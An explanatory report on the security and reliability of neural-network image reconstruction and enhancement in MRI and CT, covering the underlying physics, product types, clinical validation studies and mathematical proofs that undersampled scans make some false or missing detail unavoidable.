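# Security and reliability of AI-based image reconstruction and enhancement in clinical imaging

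## How scanner measurements become the image a radiologist reads

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scanners record signals, and a computer calculates the image from them. For decades, this calculation followed fixed mathematical rules. Many scanners now use a neural network trained on other people's scans for part of it, and some hospitals run a second network on the finished image to remove noise or sharpen it. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man in Bern whose hip was scanned twice in one examination, once conventionally and once with a faster scan that a Siemens network turned into images. The faster series showed cartilage coming away from the head of the thigh bone, while the conventional series showed an intact joint.

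AI reconstruction uses a trained network to perform all or part of the conversion of a scanner's raw measurements into an image. AI enhancement uses a trained network to denoise, sharpen or enlarge an existing image. The difference matters because only reconstruction can use the original measurements.

### What the scanner measures

An MRI scanner holds the body in a strong magnetic field, disturbs its hydrogen nuclei with a radio pulse and records the signal that comes back. While recording, it applies weaker fields that vary across the body and shift the phase of the signal according to where the signal came from. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that each recorded sample is one value of the Fourier transform of the tissue's magnetisation. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different spacings and directions, and each sample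 gives the strength of one pattern over the whole slice. The samples form a grid called k-space, whose points do not correspond to points in the body.

In CT, an X-ray tube circles the patient while a detector on the far side records how much of the beam gets through. The logarithm of each reading gives the sum of the tissue's X-ray absorption along one straight line. The full set of these sums, arranged by angle, is called the sinogram.

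Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, describe both machines with one equation, the forward model:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the true image as a long list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements (the raw data), and e is noise. The matrix A represents the physics of the scanner. In CT, A sums pixel values along lines (the Radon transform). In MRI, A combines a Fourier transform with a mask that marks which points of k-space the scanner measured and a map of how strongly each receiver coil picks up signal from each part of the body. Reconstruction has to work backwards from y to x.

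Recovering the image is easy if the scanner samples the whole k-space grid, but that takes time. Çukur and colleagues put a standard brain protocol at 20 to 30 minutes and a cardiac one at 30 to 60, and estimate that advanced reconstruction could cut these to 5 to 10 and 10 to 20 minutes. Patients find it hard to lie still for so long, and movement spoils the images. Long scans also limit how many patients a hospital can scan in a day. Scanners therefore undersample, collecting one k-space sample in R at an acceleration factor of R. Factors of 2 to 4 were routine before neural networks were used for reconstruction. CT scans are quick, but they expose patients to radiation. A weaker beam lowers the dose but increases the noise e, and measuring from fewer angles also lowers the dose but removes rows from A.

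When measurements are missing, many different images fit the data equally well. If an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, a measurement of 10 could come from pixel values of 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. Adding 4 to one pixel and subtracting 4 from the other changes the image but not the measurement. The null space of the measurement operator A is the set of all such changes, meaning every z for which Az = 0. Since A(x + z) = Ax, the images x and x + z cannot be told apart from the data alone.

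For an MRI scan with a single coil, the null space contains every image made up only of wave patterns the scanner skipped. Extra coils shrink the null space because each one weights the body differently, which is why moderate undersampling works without assumptions about anatomy. Noise effectively enlarges it, because a change in the image that A shrinks almost to nothing is lost in the noise e. The signal from a small tear or nodule spreads over much of k-space, so an undersampled scan usually records part of it and misses the rest. Anything the final image shows in the missing part did not come from this patient's measurements, and the mathematical arguments that some false detail is unavoidable start from this fact.

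### Filling the gap by rule

Conventional reconstruction uses physics and fixed mathematical rules, with no network trained on other patients. In MRI, if the k-space grid is complete, one inverse Fourier transform per coil gives the image. If the grid has gaps, the crudest remedy is to fill them with zeros and transform anyway, but this makes copies of the anatomy fold over one another, an artifact called aliasing. The classic method for CT is filtered backprojection. The computer filters the readings from each angle to sharpen edges, then smears them back across the image along the paths the X-rays took. The overlapping smears from all the angles build up the anatomy. This method is fast, but at low dose its images contain a lot of noise.

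A more flexible approach treats reconstruction as a search. As Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, set it out, the computer looks for the image x that minimises

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

The first term is small when applying the forward model to the image gives values close to the measurements, a property called data consistency. The second term, the regulariser, penalises images that look wrong by some chosen standard, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Adding a null-space component to x does not change the first term, so only the regulariser determines that part of the image.

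In compressed sensing, the best-known version, R adds up the sizes of the image's wavelet coefficients, which describe the image as a combination of small localised ripples. Medical images need few large coefficients. The algorithm calculates what the scanner would have measured if the current image were correct, compares that with y and adjusts the image to reduce the difference. It then sets small wavelet coefficients to zero and repeats the process. Heckel and colleagues point out that R can be read as the negative logarithm of a probability, so a regulariser is in effect an assumption about which images are likely. Even the conventional method therefore relies on an assumption to fill in what the scanner did not measure, but that assumption is generic (images are mostly smooth, with a few edges) and not specific to any anatomy. When the method goes wrong, it tends to over-smooth fine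 structures or leave blocky patches, and an operator who notices can reduce λ and accept more residual noise and aliasing.

### Filling the gap from other patients' scans

A trained network replaces that generic guess with one learned from examples. Network designs differ mainly in how often they refer back to the patient's own data.

The simplest type of network takes a poor image and returns a better one. Developers train it on pairs of images, typically a full-quality scan and a version of the same scan with measurements removed or noise added, and adjust the network until its output from the poor image is close to the good one. Super-resolution works the same way, with low- and high-resolution pairs. The input can be a zero-filled image inside the scanner's reconstruction software or a finished image from the archive. *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*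 (Sim, Yap and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors from the manufacturer AIRS Medical, describes SwiftMR, a commercial product that works on finished images. Its developers trained the network on about three million image slices, which they had degraded by adding noise to the raw k-space data and deleting samples in several patterns. In clinical use, the network receives no k-space data. It produces its output in one pass, and no step compares that output with the scanner's measurements.

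Direct mapping reconstructs the image without a forward model. AUTOMAP, an early system of this type, feeds k-space into a network whose first layers connect every input to every output. The network has to learn the Fourier transform from examples, along with the rest of the reconstruction.

Unrolled networks put the physics back. They take the iterative search described above, fix the number of rounds, and train a network to do the regulariser's job in each one. In the variational network, which Heckel and colleagues give as an early example, one round is

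xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηₜAᵀ(Axₜ − y) + CNNₜ(xₜ)

The middle term is the data-consistency step. Axₜ is what the scanner would have measured if the patient matched the current image, and the step changes the image to reduce the mismatch between Axₜ and y, with ηₜ controlling the size of the change. The last term is a convolutional network, trained together with the rest, that removes what it has learned to treat as noise or aliasing. Related "plug-and-play" methods use a ready-made denoising network inside a conventional algorithm and need no retraining when the scan pattern changes.

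Data consistency does not stop a network from adding false structure that lies in the null space. Such structure does not change the mismatch with y, so the next data-consistency step leaves it in place. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter variant, called the null-space shuttle, that lets the network alter only the part of the image that the scanner did not measure. This protects the measured part, but the network can no longer remove noise from it and can still add false structure to the unmeasured part.

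Generative models learn what complete scans look like without using undersampled data. Diffusion models are now the most prominent type. To train one, developers add noise to good images in many small steps and teach a network to undo each step. To reconstruct a patient's scan, the computer starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it step by step, correcting the image towards the measurements after each step. The same network can be used with any sampling pattern, and it produces detailed images. Çukur and colleagues list susceptibility to hallucinations among the drawbacks of generative models, and in 2025 they placed these models mainly in basic research. By then, purely data-driven networks had reached commercial use, and most physics-guided designs, including unrolled ones, were in clinical validation, with some already approved.

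| Design | What comes from this patient | What comes from training data |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised least squares (conventional) | Raw data, compared with the image in every round | Nothing; a person writes the rule |
| Image-to-image network | One starting image | The change from a poor image to a good one |
| Direct mapping | Raw data, used once | The scanner's physics and the usual look of anatomy |
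| Unrolled network | Raw data, compared with the image in every round | The clean-up between comparisons |
| Diffusion model | Raw data, used to steer each step | A full model of what scans look like |

### What counts as a hallucination

An artifact is anything in an image that does not correspond to the patient, and conventional methods produce many of them. Radiologists learn to recognise aliasing, the ripples beside sharp edges when k-space is cut short, and the streaks that dense bone or metal leaves on CT. Neural networks can produce errors that are harder to recognise. In 2025, Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a definition of these errors. It is a research proposal and has no regulatory force.

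They rate every error on two scales, plausibility and impact. An error above some threshold of plausibility is a hallucination. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device worse at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. Errors below the threshold are ordinary errors, which users can recognize and trace to a known shortcoming of the machine.

Two flawed CT images illustrate the contrast. In the first, lines run across the picture because the scanner covered a limited range of angles. Both the lines and their cause are easy to recognize. A super-resolution network produced the second from a version of the scan with a quarter of the original sampling. The resulting image shows two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots that the patient did not have, all of them believable. These errors become evident only by comparison with a reference image, made from complete measurements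 of the same patient by a conventional method. Granstedt and colleagues count both images as impactful errors but only the second as a hallucination. They conclude that a network could make fewer serious errors than the method it replaces and still lead to worse care, if readers miss the errors it does make.

Real structures can disappear in the same way. Çukur and colleagues call it "leakage" when features common in the training scans appear in the image of a patient who lacks them, and "loss" when real features fail to appear. Showing healthy-looking tissue in place of a lesion is as plausible an error as showing a false lesion, and it is harder to notice.

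The definition's proposers acknowledge a weakness: plausibility depends on who is looking and for what purpose. They leave it to others to measure the threshold. A false bowel loop might fool a surgeon but not an abdominal radiologist, and the observer may even be another program. An error's impact can also change, since one that did no harm in the first report may matter to someone who retrieves the image years later with a different question. Still, the definition singles out plausibility, which is what makes these errors hard to manage. Buğday and colleagues count any important feature that a model wrongly adds or removes, whether or not it looks plausible, so their definition might include an obvious smear over an organ.

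### Products and how widely hospitals use them

*The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (Fransen, Roest and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,046 exhibitors at the main American and European radiology congresses of 2023 and 2024 and found 14 products that use AI to shorten MRI scans. Most either denoise images from a quick scan or reconstruct images from reduced raw data. SubtleSYNTH uses the images the scanner acquired to generate a type of image it did not acquire. Two other products do no reconstruction and save time by adjusting or shortening the scanning protocol.

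The large scanner manufacturers all sell their own AI reconstruction software. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* lists AIR Recon DL from GE HealthCare, Deep Resolve from Siemens Healthineers, SmartSpeed AI from Philips, AiCE from Canon and uAIFI DeepRecon from United Imaging. Deep Resolve is a family of tools. According to Siemens Healthineers' *Deep Resolve* page, Gain removes noise using a noise map from the scan itself, Boost (the tool in the Bern case) reconstructs the image from raw data, and Sharp raises resolution while keeping the result consistent with the raw data. For CT, *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images* names GE's TrueFidelity, on sale since 2019, as the first commercial product. Such networks usually reach the hospital with their training frozen, so they do not keep learning from the patients scanned there.

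The labels given to these products don't always match how they work. *Recent trends* classifies AIR Recon DL as post-processing, while Fransen and colleagues classify it as raw-data reconstruction. *Deep learning-based thin-section MRI reconstruction improves tumour detection and delineation* describes the network as part of the scanner's reconstruction chain, with k-space as its input. That makes it AI reconstruction, although the work it does, removing noise and edge ripples, is close to enhancement. The network has 4.4 million adjustable parameters and was trained on pairs of near-perfect and ordinary images, and the user chooses how strongly it denoises. SwiftMR is AI enhancement because it works on finished images, although its makers and users speak of "reconstruction".

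Hard figures on the use of AI reconstruction are scarce. GE HealthCare's *MR image reconstruction with AIR Recon DL* page gives an estimate of more than 80 million patients since 2020. The company calculated this from its installed machines, assuming 20 scans a day, five and a half days a week, up to September 2025, so the true number could be much higher or lower. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of UK radiology departments used some form of AI in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. The most common use, at 58%, was helping radiologists spot features on scans, and the announcement does not list reconstruction separately. A department could easily run a reconstruction network without considering itself a user of AI, because the network may have come as a scanner option.

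In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared an extended version of AIR Recon DL, allowing GE to sell it for use on all parts of the body and patients of all ages. According to GE's summary, it is an optional feature of the scanner software that a hospital unlocks with a purchased key. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database lists a further clearance for the product on 13 August 2026.

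### From the detector to the report

Suppose a patient has a knee MRI on a scanner with AI reconstruction, at a hospital that also runs an add-on enhancement server. The coils pick up the signal and pass it to the reconstruction computer beside the scanner, where the first network processes it. Nobody inspects the raw data, called k-space, before this step. Doing so would be of little use, because k-space looks like a bright smudge on a screen, and no one could recognise a torn ligament in it.

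The image then appears on the console, where the technologist running the scan is the first person who can see it. The technologist checks mainly for movement, wrong positioning and missing coverage, while the patient is still on the table and the scan can be repeated. Sometimes the image can also be compared with one made without the network. *Artificial intelligence based image quality enhancement in liver MRI* notes that AIR Recon DL can produce such a second series from the same measurements. A discrepancy between the two series would be a reason to look more closely. If the scan was undersampled, however, the second series is not a true reference image, because it is made from the same incomplete measurements.

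Next the scanner saves the image in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and sends it over the hospital network. The image may go straight to the PACS, the archive that stores and distributes images, but in this hospital it goes first to the enhancement server, which runs the second network. Çukur and colleagues mention servers tied to the PACS and secure local clusters as ways to get around the scanner's limited computing power. These options add delay and complicate data routing. A server that receives only DICOM files also has no raw data, so it cannot run a data-consistency step against the original measurements. In the image it receives, an error from the first network looks like any other part of the knee. Someone could also tamper with the data or the software at every transfer between machines.

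Whether the technologist sees the server's output depends on where the hospital sends it. In the Singapore hospital where Sim and colleagues tested SwiftMR, the server returned the enhanced series to the console so the technologist could check it. If the series goes only to the PACS, the first person to see it is the radiologist reporting the examination.

Other programs read from the same archive. Çukur and colleagues list software that outlines organs, extracts numerical features from tissue, classifies disease or predicts its course, all using the reconstructed image. Such a program can run as soon as the file arrives, hours before a radiologist opens it.

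Unsupervised processing is processing that no person inspects before its output is used. If the knee images go from the enhancement server into a program that measures cartilage thickness, and the measurement enters the patient's record before anyone has opened the images, both the enhancement and the measurement were unsupervised. If a radiologist looks at the images first, the enhancement was supervised, even though the radiologist may have missed a convincing hallucination. In machine learning, "unsupervised" has a different meaning. It describes training without labels or matched examples, which is how diffusion models usually learn. Whether a person checks a model's output does not depend on how the model was trained.

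## The case for using AI reconstruction in routine care

Supporters of AI reconstruction argue that radiologists reach the same diagnoses from faster scans as from standard ones, and that patients benefit from a shorter scan, especially those who cannot lie still. Clinical researchers have tested the first claim far more often. Knee scans are convenient for testing it because surgeons often look inside the joint afterwards and can confirm or correct what the scan showed.

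### Shorter scans and what they are good for

In *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), Patricia Johnson and colleagues at New York University scanned 170 patients twice, first with the hospital's usual knee protocol and then with a faster one in which a neural network reconstructed the images. The usual protocol already ran at twofold acceleration, and the AI protocol ran at fourfold. The average scan time fell from 9 minutes 56 seconds to 5 minutes 33 seconds, according to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*.

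Other groups report similar reductions in scan time. Karaś, Mulawa and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion-Specific Clinical Validation of Deep-Learning-Accelerated Knee MRI*, reviewed 22 clinical studies and found that scan time commonly fell by a third to a half. They warn against attributing the whole reduction to the network, because most of the protocols also used other methods to speed up scanning, such as recording several slices at once. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compared 113 pairs of head, neck and spine image series from 26 patients, using Siemens' Deep Resolve.

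Small children often need a general anaesthetic to keep still in an MRI scanner, and in an emergency doctors may choose CT instead, which exposes the child to radiation. In *Ultra-Fast Sub-Minute Brain MRI with Deep-Learning-reconstruction*, Altmann, Grauhan and colleagues (2026) scanned awake children aged up to six. Their protocol took 47 seconds, compared with 202 seconds for a comparable conventional one. Two of the 38 children were too agitated to scan. In 13 of the 36 examinations analysed, staff had to repeat at least one series because the child moved, but a repeat took only about 15 seconds. Four radiologists looking for bleeding, a mass or raised pressure had at least acceptable confidence in 94.4% of the examinations. The slices were 5 mm thick, too thick to show small strokes reliably, and the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many anaesthetics or CT scans were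 avoided.

Some departments use the network to get sharper images instead of much shorter scans. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 conventional knee scans with 75 AI ones at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The AI protocol was only 44 seconds shorter, but its pixels were half as wide and readers preferred its images. However, in the main front-view series, the scanner was set to measure 352 points across the image with AI and 384 without, so the finer pixels came from software rather than finer measurement.

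Shortening a scan does not increase patient numbers proportionally, because staff still need time to get one patient off the table and the next one on. If that takes ten minutes, the saving at NYU would cut each appointment from about 20 minutes to 15.5. The scanner could then take 28% more patients, although the scan itself would be nearly 80% faster. Karaś and colleagues found that the knee studies had not systematically measured throughput, comfort, repeat examinations or cost. More scans also mean more work for radiologists, as Frank Roemer of the University of Erlangen–Nuremberg pointed out in a commentary on the NYU study.

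AI reconstruction might help most where scanners are scarce. Rastogi, Brugnara and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-learning-based reconstruction of undersampled MRI to reduce scan times*, estimate that about 70% of the world's population has little or no access to MRI, and name long scans as one of the reasons. Enhancement software can also extend the life of old equipment. Haller and colleagues (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, show one such product improving a brain image from a 19-year-old scanner.

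In CT, the hoped-for benefit is a lower radiation dose, with the network removing the extra noise. The MRI trials cannot show whether this is safe, because CT noise has a different origin and pattern, and detecting a faint lung nodule or liver lesion is a different task from detecting a torn ligament. Low-dose CT needs its own trials, as do similar reductions in PET dose or injected contrast agent.

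### Do radiologists reach the same diagnosis?

Johnson and colleagues used an interchangeability test. Two radiologists reading the same conventional scan do not always agree, so their usual rate of agreement is the baseline. The test compares this baseline with how often they agree when one reads the conventional scan and the other reads the AI scan of the same patient. The scans are considered interchangeable if agreement falls by less than a margin fixed in advance, which was 5 percentage points in this study.

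Six specialists scored how likely each abnormality was in each knee. For the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the joint, agreement was 95.8% within one protocol and 94.9% across the two. For the lateral meniscus, the outer of the knee's two cartilage pads, it was 88.2% and 86.9%. All the major structures met the criterion, and readers rated the AI images higher for overall quality. In *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning MRI Aesthetics and Building Confidence*, an interview by NYU's imaging centre, CAI2R, Johnson explains that the team had added a little noise to the AI images because radiologists found them too smooth and worried about missing detail. With the noise, they often could not tell which images were which. This makes the comparison fairer, although the noise contains no information about the patient.

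Agreement between scans doesn't show that either is accurate, because if both blur the same small tear, both radiologists miss it and the result still counts as a success. Johnson and colleagues named comparison with surgical findings as an important next step.

Another NYU-led team, under Jan Vosshenrich, did compare scans with surgery. Yee's *Deep-learning technique boosts diagnostic ability of fast knee MRI* describes their 2025 study of 124 adults who had a sixfold-accelerated scan lasting 4 minutes 49 seconds, followed by arthroscopy, in which a surgeon inspects the joint through a small camera. The seven radiologists who read the scans did very well on ligaments but less well on the lateral meniscus, where they detected 76% of the tears. The patients had no conventional scan for comparison, so the study cannot show whether a slower scan would have revealed the rest.

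Johnson and a partly different team later made that comparison in 1,055 patients whose hospital had moved to faster protocols in stages. The table lists sensitivity (the share of real defects that readers detected), then specificity (the share of intact structures that they called intact). Both studies used surgery as the reference.

| Structure | Vosshenrich: sixfold AI scan | Staged study: conventional, 9:56 | Staged study: AI, 4:49 |
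|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cruciate ligament | 100% / 99% | 85% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
| Posterior cruciate ligament | 100% / 100% | not reported | not reported |
| Medial meniscus | 90% / 95% | 94% / 91% | 94% / 89% |
| Lateral meniscus | 76% / 97% | 68% / 94% | 67% / 94% |
| Cartilage | 85% / 88% | not assessed | not assessed |

The lateral meniscus is hard to judge on either kind of scan, so the network did not cause most of the missed tears. The apparent gain for the anterior cruciate ligament is uncertain, because the protocols were used in different periods and on different patients. Results were worse in children than in adults. In a separate group of 44 young patients that Karaś and colleagues describe, the fast scan detected 71% of medial tears, 65% of lateral tears and 55% of cartilage defects.

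Rastogi and colleagues tested a higher acceleration, tenfold, on brain scans of 528 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, from 32 institutions. They converted finished images back into simulated k-space, discarded nine-tenths of it and used an unrolled network to reconstruct images from the rest. A second network outlined the tumour in the original and reconstructed images. The two outlines of the contrast-enhancing tumour had a median overlap score of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, and the median difference in volume was 0.01 cubic centimetres. The calculated time until the tumour progressed was the same for both sets of images in 374 of 393 patients.

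That is good evidence for measuring large tumours automatically, but it doesn't test the reading of small lesions. No patient had a tenfold-accelerated scan either, and Fransen and colleagues warn that results from simulated raw data may not hold for real data. Johnson doubts that tenfold acceleration would work for a small meniscal tear, because too little data would remain, but thinks it might work for screening or larger abnormalities.

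### Why supporters trust the images

Johnson describes the network as an extension of compressed sensing with a learned regulariser, and rejects the comparison with image generators such as DALL·E. She argues that the data-consistency step still ties the result to the patient's measurements. This argument is strong for the part of the image that the scanner measured, but it does not cover the null space, which the scanner did not measure, or enhancement products that receive only finished images. Haller and colleagues add that manufacturers publish little about how their products work, so it is hard for a hospital to know how strictly a given product enforces data consistency.

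Haller and colleagues note that compressed sensing raised similar fears of new artifacts when it was introduced, but is now standard and largely uncontroversial. They expect AI hallucinations to be rare at the acceleration levels recommended for clinical use, though they acknowledge that few researchers have studied them. The precedent is less reassuring because the two methods fail differently. A radiologist is more likely to recognise the blocky patches of compressed sensing as a fault than to recognise an AI hallucination as one.

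Supporters also point out that conventional images are an imperfect standard. The clearest evidence comes from a study of 116 patients by Walter and colleagues, summarised by Karaś and colleagues. They reconstructed knee scans of the same length and settings both conventionally and with a neural network, then compared the readings with surgical findings. Readers detected 50% of cartilage defects on the conventional images and 65% on the AI images, with specificity unchanged at 91%. Because the scans were matched, the improvement probably came from the reconstruction. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* describes a study in which AI-accelerated brain scans showed acute stroke damage better than conventional ones.

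Finally, a slow scan carries a risk because the patient has more time to move. Johnson says the fast protocol often gave better images than full scans with data removed afterwards, partly for this reason. The size of this benefit is uncertain. Karaś and colleagues found that researchers had measured movement inconsistently and that some had excluded technically inadequate scans. Rastogi and colleagues also excluded examinations with heavy motion. These exclusions probably make the benefit of a short scan look smaller than it is, since the patients who move most have the most to gain.

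### What an equivalence study can miss

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. It succeeds only if the whole confidence interval, the range of plausible differences, stays within that margin. In the staged NYU study, sensitivity for lateral meniscal tears was 68% with the conventional protocol and 67% with AI, but the AI protocol did not meet the criterion because the study had too few patients to rule out a larger loss. For the anterior cruciate ligament, the AI protocol met the criterion for both sensitivity and specificity.

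Many studies set no margin and report only that they found no significant difference, which is much weaker evidence. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced radiologists read scans of 120 men at full sampling and at simulated threefold and sixfold acceleration. The probability that a man with significant cancer got a higher suspicion score than a man without it fell from 0.86 to 0.82 and then 0.80 as acceleration increased. The researchers reported no significant reduction because the p-value was 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But only 25 of the men had significant cancer, and the confidence interval for the change at sixfold acceleration ran from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12, which would matter to patients.

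The readers' quality scores did not reflect this trend. They rated the images accelerated sixfold 2.81 out of 4 overall, against 2.74 for the full scans. When readers could also use a second, unaccelerated type of image, the decline in detection was smaller, from 0.88 to 0.85. Speeding up only part of an examination may therefore be less risky than the results for a single series suggest.

Rare errors are even harder to rule out. Suppose a network erases an important finding in one patient in 1,000. A study of 170 patients has about a 16% chance of including at least one such case. One case would lower the agreement between readers by at most 0.6 percentage points, well inside a 5-point margin. A study would need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and someone would still have to recognise the error. Rare injuries pose the same problem. Karaś and colleagues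 note that two of the surgical studies each included only one torn posterior cruciate ligament, so a perfect score for that ligament is very weak evidence of accuracy.

Combining studies helps only if they measured the right outcomes. Haller and colleagues asked manufacturers for the published evidence on their products and received 93 studies covering 12,177 patients. Readers judged how the images looked in 94% of the studies, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Fransen and colleagues, whose search ended in June 2024, found no published clinical validation for four of 14 commercial products. They examined up to three papers for each of the other ten and found no prospective study with more than 100 patients and no analysis of hallucinations.

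Results from one system may not hold for another. Johnson's training set contained no knees with metal in them, and she would use a conventional method for such patients. Karaś and colleagues support adopting the fast knee protocols if each hospital checks its own combination of scanner, settings and software version, and checks again after a change.

Manufacturers helped with much of this research, which is hard to avoid when the software is proprietary. Karaś and colleagues list 16 of their 22 knee studies as having industry ties, such as supplied software, grants, patents or company employees among the authors. These include the 170-patient study and Vosshenrich's. Some of the 22 also share investigators and probably patients, so they amount to fewer than 22 independent tests. According to FAU's *New paper published in Radiology* (2023), the US National Institutes of Health funded the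 project that produced the 170-patient study, and Meta's AI researchers took part in it. *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*, by Bash, Wang and colleagues, reports a prospective multicentre trial, and five of its nine authors worked for Subtle Medical, which sells enhancement software. Rastogi and colleagues had public and charitable funding and released their software as open source, so other hospitals can repeat their test on their own scans.

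## The case that missing measurements make false detail unavoidable

Clinical trials show how a product performed on the patients who took part, but not how well the best possible product could do with the same measurements. Anders Hansen, Vegard Antun, Ben Adcock, Nina Gottschling and other mathematicians have studied this limit and argue that hallucinations come from the reconstruction problem as well as from the network. If a scanner skips measurements, a method that restores fine detail very accurately for some patients may have to get it wrong for others or become oversensitive to noise. Better training can change which patients the method fails, but it cannot supply the missing data.

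Gottschling, Antun and colleagues broadened their central paper, *The Troublesome Kernel*, as they revised it ("kernel" is another word for null space). In the 2020 version, they set out to explain why deep learning is typically unstable in image reconstruction. The peer-reviewed version, published in SIAM Review in 2025, covers all reconstruction methods, with or without a neural network.

### Two patients with the same measurement

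Suppose the earlier scanner, which measures only the sum of two pixels, reads 10 for two patients. One is healthy, with uniform tissue and pixel values of (5,5). The other has a lesion that appears as a bright spot, with values of (9,1).

The reconstruction program receives the number 10 both times, so it cannot distinguish the two patients. If it draws (9,1), it shows the real lesion correctly but gives the healthy patient a false one. If it draws (5,5), the healthy patient's image is correct but the other patient's lesion disappears. The average, (7,3), is wrong by 2 in every pixel for both patients and shows a faint spot that neither of them has. A data-consistency check would pass all three images, because each adds up to 10.

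The error a program makes depends on what it learned from other patients. Suppose 99 of every 100 patients with a reading of 10 are healthy. A program that always draws (5,5) is right for 99% of them and would do well in most tests, but it misses every lesion. An ideal diffusion model would draw each image as often as it occurs among real patients with that reading. It would therefore draw a false lesion for one in 100 healthy patients and still miss 99% of the real lesions.

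Real scans involve far more numbers. Gottschling and colleagues give the example of an MRI slice of 256 by 256 pixels, or 65,536 unknowns. If the scanner collects a quarter of k-space, it has 16,384 measurements, and the null space has 49,152 dimensions. Most changes in the null space would turn a brain into something that looks nothing like a brain. The dilemma arises only if two images that could both belong to real patients differ by a change that is in the null space or very close to it.

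"Very close" matters because a lesion usually leaves some trace in the data. Suppose the scanner also records one-hundredth of the difference between the two pixels. This second reading is 0 for the healthy patient and 0.08 for the patient with the lesion. If the noise is much smaller than 0.08, the program can tell the two patients apart. If the noise is about that large, a program that ignores the faint signal will make the same mistakes as before, while in a program that responds to it, noise alone can make a lesion appear or vanish.

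### What Gottschling and colleagues proved

The theorems express these two situations as inequalities. Ψ is the reconstruction method, and Ψ(y) is the image it makes from the measurements y. The Lipschitz constant L of Ψ is the largest factor by which Ψ can magnify a difference between two sets of measurements, so a stable method has a small L.

Their theorem on "detail transfer" concerns a method that correctly reconstructs a detail the scanner barely registers. Such a method will also draw the detail for a patient who lacks it. Let x be the image without the detail and d the detail itself. Assume that the detail's trace in the data is small, ‖Ad‖ ≤ δ, and that the method reconstructs x + d from its noiseless measurements with an error of at most δ. Then, for any noise e no larger than δ,

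‖Ψ(Ax + e) − (x + d)‖ ≤ (1 + 2L)δ

The two patients' measurements differ by at most 2δ, from the detail's trace and the noise combined, so their reconstructions differ by at most 2Lδ. The reconstruction of x + d is off by at most δ, and adding this to 2Lδ proves the bound. If δ is tiny and L is moderate, the patient without the detail gets an image that contains it. Swapping the two patients' roles gives the opposite error, in which a real detail disappears.

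Stability does not prevent this. A stable method gives similar images for similar measurements, so the detail carries over from one patient to the other.

To demonstrate this, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a brain image with two added drawings, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse, from a simulated fivefold-accelerated scan. The Mickey Mouse lay in the null space, while the thumb left a strong trace in the measurements. Given the measurements of the plain brain, the network drew the Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. They did the same for CT with the letters "SIAM", using measurements from 50 angles. Because they designed the Mickey Mouse and the letters to be nearly invisible in the measurements and trained the networks to reproduce them, these examples show how false detail can arise, but not how often it does in practice.

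A method can avoid detail transfer if L is large, so that it responds strongly to faint traces. The theorem on accuracy and stability gives the price. Suppose two images x and x′ have measurements that differ by at most η, and the method reconstructs both with an error below η. Then, close to the measurements of x, it must magnify some differences by a factor of at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η) / η

If the images differ by 1 and their measurements by 0.01, a method that reconstructs both to within 0.01 must amplify changes in the measurements by a factor of at least 98. Noise of size 0.01 can then change the reconstructed image by almost 1, the difference between the two patients' images. The factor rises as the method becomes more accurate. A method that reconstructs one image well and a very similar one badly has the same problem.

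Ordinary training pushes networks in this direction because it rewards a small error on every training image, even when two images have nearly identical measurements. Developers can counteract this by adding noise to the training data. Gottschling and colleagues trained three networks, one with no noise, one with a little and one with a lot. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

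### Good test results and rare failures

Another of their theorems shows that good results on a test set don't rule out false details in other images. Suppose a method has a small error on every image in some finite set, which may include all the training and test images. Then there are infinitely many larger collections containing that set in which the method adds a false detail to practically every other image. More precisely, if a new patient's image from such a collection has a probability of at most q of belonging to the finite set, the probability of a false detail is at least 1 − q.

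This result proves that such collections exist, but it does not show that the patients of any hospital form one. It does mean that good test scores alone cannot rule out hallucinations. The same theorem also shows that, for each of these collections, an algorithm with information about the collection, such as which images are possible, can build networks that avoid the errors.

Even such knowledge may not be enough to train the best network. Gottschling and colleagues prove that, for some collections of images, any stable method that fits the training set closely enough will fall short of the best achievable accuracy on images outside it. TheScienceBreaker's *Mathematical paradoxes unearth the boundaries of AI* describes a related result, that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can produce it, regardless of the data or computing power available.

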